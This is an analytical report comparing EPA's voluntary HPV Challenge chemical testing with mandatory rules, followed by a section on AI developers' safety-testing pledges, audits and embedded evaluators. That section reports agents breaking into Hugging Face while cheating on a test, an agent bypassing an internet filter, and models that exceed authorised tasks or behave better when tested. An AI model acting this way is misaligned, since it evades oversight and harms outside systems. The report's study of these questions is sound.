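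The coalition's final submission included a new 28-day rodent study, a type of test that normally uses 40 animals. The highest dose with no harmful effect was 779 milligrams per kilogram for males and 859 for females, compared with 863 in the 1981 result. The coalition inferred reproductive and developmental effects from a 1996 test on a similar substance, toldimfos, instead of running the combined test.

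Bishop and colleagues present this as an example of EPA asking for a test despite animal-welfare concerns, with the new study showing essentially what the old one had. But they date the new study to 2003 and EPA's letter to 2004, so the letter can't have prompted the study. The new study also did more than duplicate the old one, which had lasted only half the standard 28 days. Nobody could be sure beforehand that doubling the exposure would leave the result almost unchanged. Still, the old study turned out to be a good guide, which supports relying on imperfect data when the aim is only to screen chemicals.

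### The public database

EPA launched the High Production Volume Information System in April 2006, after the deadline for making all the data public. A year later it held 348 submissions covering 873 chemicals. EPA staff had to enter most of the data by hand and check it.

The database was also hard to use. Denison found that it didn't clearly separate first drafts from final submissions. It often listed several studies of the same effect without saying which result to use, and the studies reported their results in different units, sometimes for the same chemical. Someone comparing how toxic 50 solvents were to fish would first have had to choose among the studies of each solvent and convert the results to a common unit. Denison expected the unit problem to last because it came from the formats EPA had accepted years earlier.

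EPA held one national conference for users in December 2006 and two regional workshops in 2007. It also paid several organisations to try out the database and report problems. The federal government's data catalogue still lists the database, EPA's *High Production Volume Information System (HPVIS)* (2014), which EPA last modified in January 2014.

### What EPA did with the data

By December 2006, EPA had run a computer program on 755 of the chemicals in the database, comparing the main results with fixed criteria for toxicity. Denison reports that the program put 213 chemicals (28%) in the top priority group, 118 in the second and 142 in the third. Ten more belonged in one of the top two groups. It could not place the other 272 (36%) because their data were incomplete or ambiguous. The program accepted sponsors' data without checking them, so the results show only whether the data were complete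 and clear enough to sort chemicals.

EPA scientists then reviewed the chemicals by hand, starting mostly with the top group. According to EPA's *About HPV Chemical Hazard Characterizations*, they wrote a document for each chemical or category that summarised the data, evaluated its quality and completeness, and gave EPA's view of the hazards. They also searched public sources and included evidence on effects outside the SIDS set, such as cancer, when they found any.

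By June 2007, EPA had circulated five drafts, all for data sets that sponsors had called final. At least two of those data sets still had gaps. Five is too few to estimate a rate, but if two in five of the 704 data sets declared complete only by their sponsors were incomplete, the share of pledges kept by July 2007 would fall from 51% to about 36%.

The agency then published its first full set of reviews, covering 101 chemicals. According to Reliable Plant, a trade website for factory managers, EPA planned to combine these reviews with exposure information and to assess and act on 3,000 HPV chemicals by 2012. EPA's *Hazard Characterizations*, a web page from the same effort, called the reviews an "initial step" in using the Challenge data.

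By 2012, Bishop and colleagues described the program EPA had set up for these assessments as obsolete, and found that the agency's use of the data had mostly stopped at screening. EPA had published action plans for ten chemicals or groups of concern. Only two of them, bisphenol A and the nonylphenol group, were high-volume chemicals, and EPA does not seem to have picked either because of data from the Challenge.

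This is partly because EPA had never had a routine for using such data. In 2005, before the first reviews appeared, GAO found that the agency did not routinely assess the risks of chemicals already on the market. Companies, state regulators or buyers may have acted on the data without EPA, but Bishop and colleagues could not tell how much the public was using it.

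## Whether legal requirements would have done better

Sponsors could turn down EPA's requests because the Challenge was voluntary. A legal order would have removed that choice and might have produced better data. EPA already had the power to order tests under section 4 of TSCA, but it had used that power so rarely that the Challenge was partly a way around it. The voluntary program compares well with the law the United States had in 1998. It is harder to compare with a law like REACH, under which a company must supply safety data to sell a chemical.

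### What EPA had ordered by 2005

GAO reported in 2005 that EPA had issued rules under section 4 of TSCA requiring tests on 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on the official inventory. EPA had also signed consent agreements, in which companies commit to run particular tests, for about 60 chemicals. The rules covered about seven chemicals a year from 1979, when EPA began reviewing chemicals under TSCA. At that rate, the original Challenge list would have taken some 400 years. Sponsors in the Challenge finished several hundred data sets in under nine years.

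GAO's count of 185 is lower than the 263 chemicals that EDF had found in EPA's own database eight years earlier. Adding the consent agreements brings GAO's count to about 245. EDF was counting "testing actions", which may have included rules that EPA started or later withdrew. GAO's figures could also explain the 550 that an EPA official quoted in 1996. EPA had formally decided not to require tests on about 250 more chemicals, so counting every chemical on which it had reached a decision gives about 500. Neither GAO nor EDF confirms this reading.

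The Challenge was far ahead of section 4 rules in assembling and publishing evidence, but its lead in producing new evidence was much smaller. A section 4 rule requires new laboratory tests that follow a set protocol, though often for only some kinds of harm. A finished Challenge data set could consist entirely of old studies and read-across, and sponsors planned few new tests.

EPA officials told GAO that a rule took two to ten years. Exposure was especially difficult to assess fully, because EPA needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with a chemical, by what route, how much and for how long. It had to estimate most of this, since nobody could measure it for thousands of chemicals. Money seems to have mattered less. In 1994 officials put the cost of issuing a rule at between $68,500 and $234,000, about what the industry expected to spend on a single chemical under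 the Challenge. EPA could have spread that cost by covering hundreds of chemicals in one rule, but it told GAO that it had little experience with such large rules.

### Agreements that bind once signed

In 1979 EPA began negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies, its one option between ordering tests and relying on pledges. A federal court in New York ruled in 1984 that EPA could not use these agreements in place of rules for chemicals that the Interagency Testing Committee, a panel of federal agencies, had designated for testing. The court reasoned that by accepting an agreement, EPA showed it thought the tests were necessary, and TSCA then required it either to begin writing a rule or to explain publicly why not.

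EPA introduced the enforceable consent agreement in 1986. A company chooses whether to sign, but EPA holds that it can then enforce the testing the company agreed to. According to GAO, testing usually began within a year, and EPA did not have to make findings on risk or exposure. ACC's representatives said they had always considered the agreements binding. Nobody had tested that in court, and EPA conceded in a legal memorandum that the matter was "not free from doubt".

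EPA's *Sunset dates of chemicals subject to final TSCA section 4*, a table of chemicals under test rules and consent agreements, shows how the two tools could work together. In July 1993 EPA issued a rule requiring tests on a group of common solvents, including acetone and ethyl acetate. By June 1994 it had stayed and revoked the rule. In January 1995 seven of the solvents returned to the list under consent agreements.

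EPA could have asked Challenge sponsors to sign agreements like these. That would have given it a remedy against a sponsor that delivered late, without having to make the section 4 findings. It would also have made the program less attractive to join, and such agreements covered only about 60 chemicals in nearly two decades. Because they bind only the companies that sign them, they would not have covered orphan chemicals.

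### The first rule for orphan chemicals

EPA had promised test rules for orphans, the chemicals that no company had sponsored. It proposed the first rule, covering 37 chemicals, on December 26, 2000. EDF supported the proposal but complained that it covered only 5% of the chemicals then without a sponsor, which implies a total of about 740. A trade group for specialty chemical makers complained that several hundred chemicals met EPA's criteria and asked why EPA had picked these 37.

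EPA's *Response to Public Comments* (2005) explains that the agency kept only chemicals with high production, substantial worker exposure, missing public data and no sponsor, and left out substances generally recognised as safe in food. EPA presumably dropped many of the other orphans because it could not show enough exposure. If so, the findings the law required limited the backstop before any company had objected or sued.

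EPA finished that reply on May 31, 2005, and published the rule more than nine months later. *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006) required tests on only 17 of the 37 chemicals. Some of the other 20 had found sponsors. For others, 2002 production figures no longer supported a finding that companies made them in substantial quantities. EPA later dropped one more, leaving 16.

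The rule was stricter than the Challenge about evidence. Industry and animal-protection groups asked EPA to accept chemical categories and estimates from molecular structure. EPA agreed that these methods could be sound but did not include them in the rule. It said that judging each proposal would have taken several rounds of rulemaking, and that nobody had identified a suitable case among the 17 chemicals. EPA reviewers decided whether an old study was good enough, using the same guidance that sponsors had used to make that judgment in the Challenge. They didn't always accept studies that departed from the specified test guidelines.

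The results came in slowly. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Chemical Testing; Receipt of Test Data* (2011) announced in June that the agency had data on 12 of the 16 chemicals in the first rule. That is 75%, against the 51% of sponsored chemicals that companies had finished by July 2007, but the comparison makes the rule look better than it was, because the 12 may not have had every required result and took more than a decade from the proposal. EPA's *Revocation of TSCA Section 4 Testing Requirements* (2012) then cancelled all the required tests for four chemicals in the rule and some of the tests for six others, in light of information the agency had received since 2006.

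Legal requirements did not always produce tests either. When EPA revised its table of section 4 chemicals in November 2018, it still listed trichloromethanesulfenyl chloride, from the 2006 rule, as having no test sponsor. Several chemicals from a 1988 rule, including the old pesticide endrin, had the same status. EPA did not give a reason in the table, but a rule binds only companies that make or process the chemical, and perhaps none still did.

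### Asking for files, then ordering tests

EPA could make companies hand over existing information much faster than it could make them run tests. In August 2006 it required makers and importers of certain orphan chemicals to report their production and exposure figures by November 14, about 90 days after the rule was published (EPA 2006). A companion rule, EPA's *Health and Safety Data Reporting; Addition of Certain Chemicals* (2006), required companies to submit unpublished health and safety studies. Six weeks later, EPA's *Withdrawal of Certain Chemical Substances from Preliminary Assessment Information Reporting* (2006) removed some of the chemicals from both rules.

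Industry representatives had recommended this order to GAO, with EPA first collecting what companies knew and then deciding which tests to require. EPA officials had objected that two sets of rules would be slow and inefficient. Both were partly right. The reporting rules took effect within weeks and could supply the kind of exposure figures EPA needed for its section 4 findings. But more than four years passed before EPA finished its next test rule.

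| Group | Proposed | Final | Time taken | Chemicals proposed | Chemicals in final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2000 | March 2006 | 5 years 3 months | 37 | 17, later 16 |
| Second | July 2008 | January 2011 | 2 years 5 months | 19 | 19, five of them repeats |
| Third | February 2010 | October 2011 | 1 year 8 months | 29 | 15 |
| Fourth | October 2011 | Apparently never | | 23, with another 22 under a new-use rule | |

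The three final rules contain 51 entries but cover only about 45 different chemicals. In January 2011 the Environmental Defense Fund pointed out that five of the 19 chemicals in the second rule were already in the first. EPA had found more gaps in the data on those five and was ordering further tests.

EDF blamed the rulemaking procedure for the delay. EPA has to publish a proposal and take comments, and the White House budget office reviews the rule before it is proposed and again before it is final. EPA did get faster, taking about a third as long on the third rule as on the first. Its staff may have learned how to write these rules, or the later chemicals may have been easier cases.

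### The last 45 chemicals

EPA's *Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (2011) reports what became of the orphans. Of the 2,782 chemicals on the original list, EPA counted 508 as orphans. Companies no longer made 405 of those at high volume. Of the remaining 103, EPA had put 63 into a test rule or received adequate data on them some other way. That left 40, to which EPA added five chemicals whose sponsors had withdrawn, for a total of 45.

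After 13 years, test rules covered about 45 of the 508 orphans, or 9%. Companies still made only 103 of the orphans in large amounts, and measured against that number, the share was about 44%. The second figure is fairer to EPA, which had no basis for a production finding once companies stopped making a chemical in large amounts.

EPA took a new approach to the last 45 chemicals. Under a 1993 policy, it generally treated exposure as substantial if a chemical reached 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 people in the general population. EPA thought it could show substantial exposure for 23 of the chemicals and proposed ordinary test orders for them. For the other 22, it proposed a significant new use rule, which would require a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before putting the chemical into a consumer product or using it in a way likely to expose 1,000 or more workers at one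 company. EPA could then limit or prohibit the use before it began.

The pairing fixed a fault in the earlier rules, under which EPA had dropped chemicals with too little exposure for a test order. A company could then expand its use of one of these chemicals, and EPA might not find out in time. With the pairing, if comments on the proposal showed that one of the 23 chemicals had too little exposure, EPA intended to move it to the new-use rule without starting again.

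In *No orphan left behind*, Denison and Tracy supported the proposal on behalf of EDF, which filed comments with 15 other groups. They wanted EPA to apply new-use rules to chemicals it had dropped from earlier proposals and to those it had removed from the Challenge for low production, because they considered the production reports spotty. They also asked for test rules on chemicals that companies had sponsored without supplying a full data set.

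EPA's *Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (2012) scheduled a public meeting for May 16, 2012. That seems to be the last official step. EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule or a withdrawal notice, so the last group of orphan chemicals were probably never subject to an order under the proposal.

### Did the threat bring companies in?

Even companies that agreed their chemicals needed more data had a good reason to avoid a test rule, because volunteering was a cheaper way to meet much the same request. A sponsor could use read-across from similar chemicals and its own judgement of old studies, while a company under a rule had to run each listed test on its own chemical. Some of the 37 chemicals in the first proposal gained sponsors after EPA had named them, which is the clearest sign that the threat of a rule worked. GAO reported that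 in some of the 250 earlier cases where EPA decided against requiring tests, the agency had started work on a rule or agreement, but companies or others provided the data it needed before it finished.

But a company that looked at EPA's record could reasonably have doubted that an order would come. A rough calculation shows how weak the financial threat was. Suppose full testing costs $250,000, the top of the range implied by the industry's estimate, and the chance of an order is one in 20, the share of unsponsored chemicals that the first proposed rule covered. The expected cost of staying out is then $12,500, less than the $20,000 that the OECD had given as the lowest cost of completing a data set. With hindsight, a company that kept making its chemical in large amounts faced odds closer to 44% and an expected cost of about $110,000, though it might not have had to pay for a decade.

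Companies also had other reasons to join. EDF was publishing the names of those that refused, their trade association had endorsed the program, and many were already sharing work through the OECD. By October 2001, sponsors had covered 2,155 chemicals, while EPA had proposed only one rule for unsponsored chemicals and had not finalized it. The industry's later extension had little legal pressure behind it and attracted sponsors for only 40% of its chemicals, but it differed from the Challenge in other ways too. The threat of regulation probably helped, mainly by making the voluntary route look cheap, but it's hard to believe that it accounts for most of the 88% sponsorship rate.

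### Did the slow rules let sponsors run late?

EPA did not publish its first final rule for orphans until 15 months after the end of 2004, when the sponsors' work was due. It did use section 4 for other chemicals before then. Its table of section 4 chemicals shows a separate test rule from April 2004 that covered more than 30 chemicals, including naphthalene and acetonitrile.

The threat of rules also fell on the wrong companies. EPA said in 2006 that it might use section 4 where sponsors left data needs unmet, including on the OECD route. But its rules focused on orphan chemicals, and it called the 2011 proposal the last in the series. The closest it came to acting on a broken pledge was to include the five chemicals whose sponsors had withdrawn. A company that signed up and then did little therefore avoided the only rules EPA was preparing under the Challenge. Denison and Tracy were still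 asking for rules on chemicals sponsored by such companies in 2012.

This fits the record of the pledges, in which companies joined readily and finished about half the work on time or within two and a half years of the deadline. It isn't proof, because pledging work is easier than finishing it. Companies also had other reasons for delay, since EPA was late with some of its comments and the OECD route depended on governments. A credible order against one late sponsor would have helped show whether the others would speed up, but EPA never tried it.

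### When the law controls the right to sell

EPA had more leverage over new chemicals. TSCA requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a chemical that is not on the inventory. GAO found that EPA's reviews had led to action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, about 11%. EPA had ordered workplace controls until more information was available, or toxicity tests once production reached a certain level, for over 1,200 of them. Companies had withdrawn their notices for over 1,600, sometimes after EPA indicated that it planned controls or testing.

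EPA could hold back a new chemical more easily than it could order tests on one already on the market, but this power didn't fill the data gap. TSCA did not require companies to test a new chemical before notifying EPA of it, and they generally didn't, so EPA mostly predicted its toxicity from similar chemicals. Some companies also dropped a chemical instead of paying to test it, which protects the public if the chemical is dangerous and is a loss if it is not.

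The European Union's REACH regulation made data a condition of sale, so a company cannot decline to provide it and still legally sell the chemical. The proposal GAO described in 2005 called for companies to register chemicals they made or imported at 1 metric ton or more a year and to add a safety report at 10. The final regulation kept both thresholds and requires more tests at 100 and 1,000 metric tons. Its deadlines ran from 2010 to 2018, with the largest volumes first. The Challenge threshold of 1 million pounds is about 454 metric tons, so many HPV chemicals fall in the upper bands, where REACH requires more than the SIDS set. REACH also covers far smaller volumes than the Challenge did.

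Canada's 1999 law took a third course. It gave ministers seven years to sort existing chemicals by exposure, persistence and toxicity, and then required them to assess the ones of concern. The ministers worked from available information, so companies did not have to test the chemicals first.

REACH dealt better with orphan chemicals than with poor data. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened registration files for chemicals above 1,000 metric tons a year, endpoint by endpoint, and found that many did not meet the legal requirements. It also had to set many endpoints aside as too complex for a formal check, typically because the company had used read-across or argued that it didn't need a test. EPA and EDF had questioned both practices in the Challenge. In 2020 the EU raised the share of files that its chemicals agency must check from 5% to 20%, an admission that 5% was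 too low.

A legal duty to submit therefore doesn't ensure that the submission is good. But when a submission is inadequate, the European agency can issue a binding decision that requires the missing test by a set date. EPA could only ask, and sponsors agreed to about half of the extra animal tests it asked for. Both voluntary and mandatory programs need expert staff to find the bad submissions first.

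GAO recommended that EPA require companies to send it copies of the health and safety studies they gave to foreign governments, so that the United States could benefit from other countries' legal requirements. Industry representatives told GAO they had no objection and expected little extra cost. GAO later closed the recommendation because EPA was "complying with the spirit" of it by evaluating narrower ways to collect the information.

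### What Congress changed in 2016

GAO had proposed that EPA be able to require tests on the basis of production volume. It marked the proposal as implemented because members of Congress had introduced bills in 2008 that would have gone further, but Congress did not change section 4 until the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016. That law lets EPA require tests by order, without writing a regulation, when it needs data for purposes such as evaluating a chemical's risk. To issue these orders, EPA no longer has to find first that the chemical may be dangerous or that exposure is substantial. EPA reported on a page updated in April 2026 that it had issued orders for nine of the next 20 chemicals undergoing risk evaluation and planned others for PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorine chemicals. The new power ends the Catch-22 for chemicals that EPA has chosen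 to examine. It does not create a general duty like Europe's, and the law bars EPA from using these orders to set a minimum data requirement for chemicals in general.

### A comparison that would settle it

Isolating the effect of making testing voluntary would require two similar groups of chemicals, ideally assigned at random, with the same endpoints, deadline and reviewers. Companies would test one group under orders and the other under pledges. EPA never set this up, because it sought pledges for the whole list first and used orders only for the chemicals that remained.

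The orphans, the chemicals that no company sponsored, are a poor control group. Four in five of them fell below the volume threshold, so their makers had less reason to spend money on them. EPA ordered tests only on orphans that met an exposure finding, which sponsored chemicals never had to meet. The test rules also barred the chemical categories and read-across (inferring a chemical's hazards from data on similar chemicals) that sponsors relied on, so a difference in results could come from the method instead of the legal requirement. REACH is no better as a comparison. It applied to different companies at different volumes, and some of its first files could draw on data that companies had already gathered for the Challenge.

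A pledge made without any threat is just as hard to find, because the Challenge itself came with a threat. The most useful study the existing records would allow is narrower. Reviewers could take chemicals that appear in both programs, compare each Challenge submission with the later European file without knowing which was which, and count how often the legal duty produced a new test that changed the conclusion.

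## What AI developers have pledged to test, and what they have done

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for dangerous abilities. They made another set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Many have also written their own safety frameworks, and on September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. Counting how many of these pledges they have kept is harder than it was for the Challenge, because nobody drew up a list of models and tests to check against.

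### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign a set of eight commitments, two of which concern testing and publication. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text.

The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They agreed to check in particular whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon or break into computers, and whether it could copy itself. They would test all major public releases this way and draw on independent experts. They also committed to publishing a report on each significant new release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings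 on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

In July 2023 these promises covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of existing models. The pledge therefore did not cover a new model that only matched the best on the market. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the September version instead covered any model stronger than the company's own best. Neither version applied the testing promise to models that a company used only internally.

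The companies took on the commitments "immediately" and intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. They set no date for any report, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept the commitments. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) lists most of them, including Mistral AI, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics and all seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July 2023. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

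The Seoul pledge went further than the White House one because each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep its risks below a level the company considered "intolerable". Each company would also publish a safety framework setting out that level and how it would keep its models below it. The deadline for publishing the thresholds was the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

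However, each company chose its own threshold, so two companies with equally dangerous models could get the same result on the same test, and only one might have promised to stop. The companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, but no outside body had the power to check.

At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided access.

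Some companies had written frameworks before Seoul. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In a typical framework, a company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, describes how it will test for that ability, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a certain level. The company usually judges its own results, though it may invite outsiders to comment, and it can rewrite the framework when it likes.

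### The accord of September 2026

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, were not among the six. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

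- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by a model to get into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
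- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the four layers commits companies to publishing anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, so a company could comply fully without the public learning what the auditor found. The accord created no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method but will meet regularly to develop standards.

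| Pledge | Who signed | Testing or publication promised | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Internal and external red-teaming; a public report on each significant release | None | Nobody |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later more | A published framework; no development or deployment above the company's risk threshold | Framework by early 2025 | No outside body |
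| Company frameworks | Each company separately | Tests for the dangerous abilities the company lists | Set by the company | The company, sometimes with invited reviewers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls and an external audit, with reports to the board | Dates added in December 2026 | An auditor the company picks |

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure compliance. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. For example, they turned the commitment on societal risks into four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator.

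The researchers gave a company a point if they found a public document from the company showing that it had done what the indicator described. They collected documents by hand, supplemented the search with a language model, and stopped at the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Some of the spread reflects differences between the companies' businesses. Wang and colleagues thought that some commitments were a poor fit for certain signatories, since a company that mostly uses other companies' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

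Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The 16 companies scored lowest on securing them, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The commitment had three indicators, so the companies could earn 48 points in total, and 17% of that is about eight. The other five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have earned all of those points, about half of their possible 15.

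These scores measure public evidence, so a zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof of what they had done. A company might also have good reason not to describe its defences against theft, so the low score on weight security may reflect secrecy more than weak security. Scores can also be too high, because a company's own statement was enough to earn a point and the researchers did not check whether it was true. The scores also don't show what the pledge changed, because a company that already did all these things in 2022 would have scored just as well.

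Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. They recommended wording commitments precisely, tailoring them to each kind of company, and having each signatory publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it had done.

### Later scorecards and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Most later scorecards have graded something other than the White House commitments. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes an index of how much developers disclose about their models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, gives OpenAI a point, for instance, for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how site owners can block it. The average score across all companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk advocacy group, gave companies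 letter grades in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, and the highest was Anthropic's C-plus. Neither index directly measures whether companies ran the tests they had promised. The drop in the Stanford average suggests that outsiders had less information about the models in 2025 than the year before, although the index also changed its criteria.

The best-known dispute over a single report concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company released to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model without a safety report. Google published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, Time, 2025). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

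Google published its report after the public could use an experimental version of the model but in time for the full launch, so whether the report was late depends partly on which of the two counts as the release. The White House pledge doesn't settle this because it required a report for each significant public release without saying when the report was due.

### Pledges that companies changed or acted on in 2026

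In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew one of the strongest promises in any company's framework, a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new scaling policy depends more on published plans and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

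A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models will come from companies that take less care. But the pledge mattered most in that situation, and Anthropic could drop it without anyone's permission. Anthropic had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its own threshold, and it is unclear how that promise fits with a policy that takes competitors into account.

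OpenAI, by contrast, paused work several times after serious incidents. In July 2026 its internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well) for two weeks. In September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI responded with a wider pause covering its most capable models.

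OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Of these examples, this is the closest to what the pledges describe, since OpenAI tested a model before release and held it back because of the results. The training pauses are weaker evidence because OpenAI ordered them only after its agents had reached systems they should not have.

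### The developers' defense

Developers can fairly say they do far more testing, and publish far more of it, than any law required when they made their first pledges. They release system cards, long documents that describe a model's tests and known problems, and they have let outsiders examine their models for years. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or deceived, how well it planned laboratory work, and how good it was at hacking. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by the US and UK governments' AI institutes with "concrete improvements" in the company's systems.

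For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR reported that this exposed several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have refused METR access and avoided the embarrassment, so the exercise is good evidence that it wanted to find the faults.

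The defense is weaker on how much outsiders could check. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its earlier work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and called for formal arrangements. Its predecessor, ARC, tested GPT-4 before launch but concluded that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version and doing its own further training on the model. Even in 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of an Anthropic risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as an internal survey and internal test suites. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR, which did not review whether the company was right to withhold evidence from the public.

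Another problem is that outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before launch. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while a company is still using it internally, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Some models can also detect tests and may behave better during them. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the July incident supports its main point.

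### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". By mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators, on very different terms.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving this kind of access to a METR team. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings,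 and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The negotiation seems to have improved METR's terms, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

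The choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, raised a question about independence. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

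OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Six staff with employee-like access; no veto over findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
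| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Evaluate and attack models | Early stage; more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitors | Access to selected versions of the model and records of the run |
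| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the insides of models to help monitor training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

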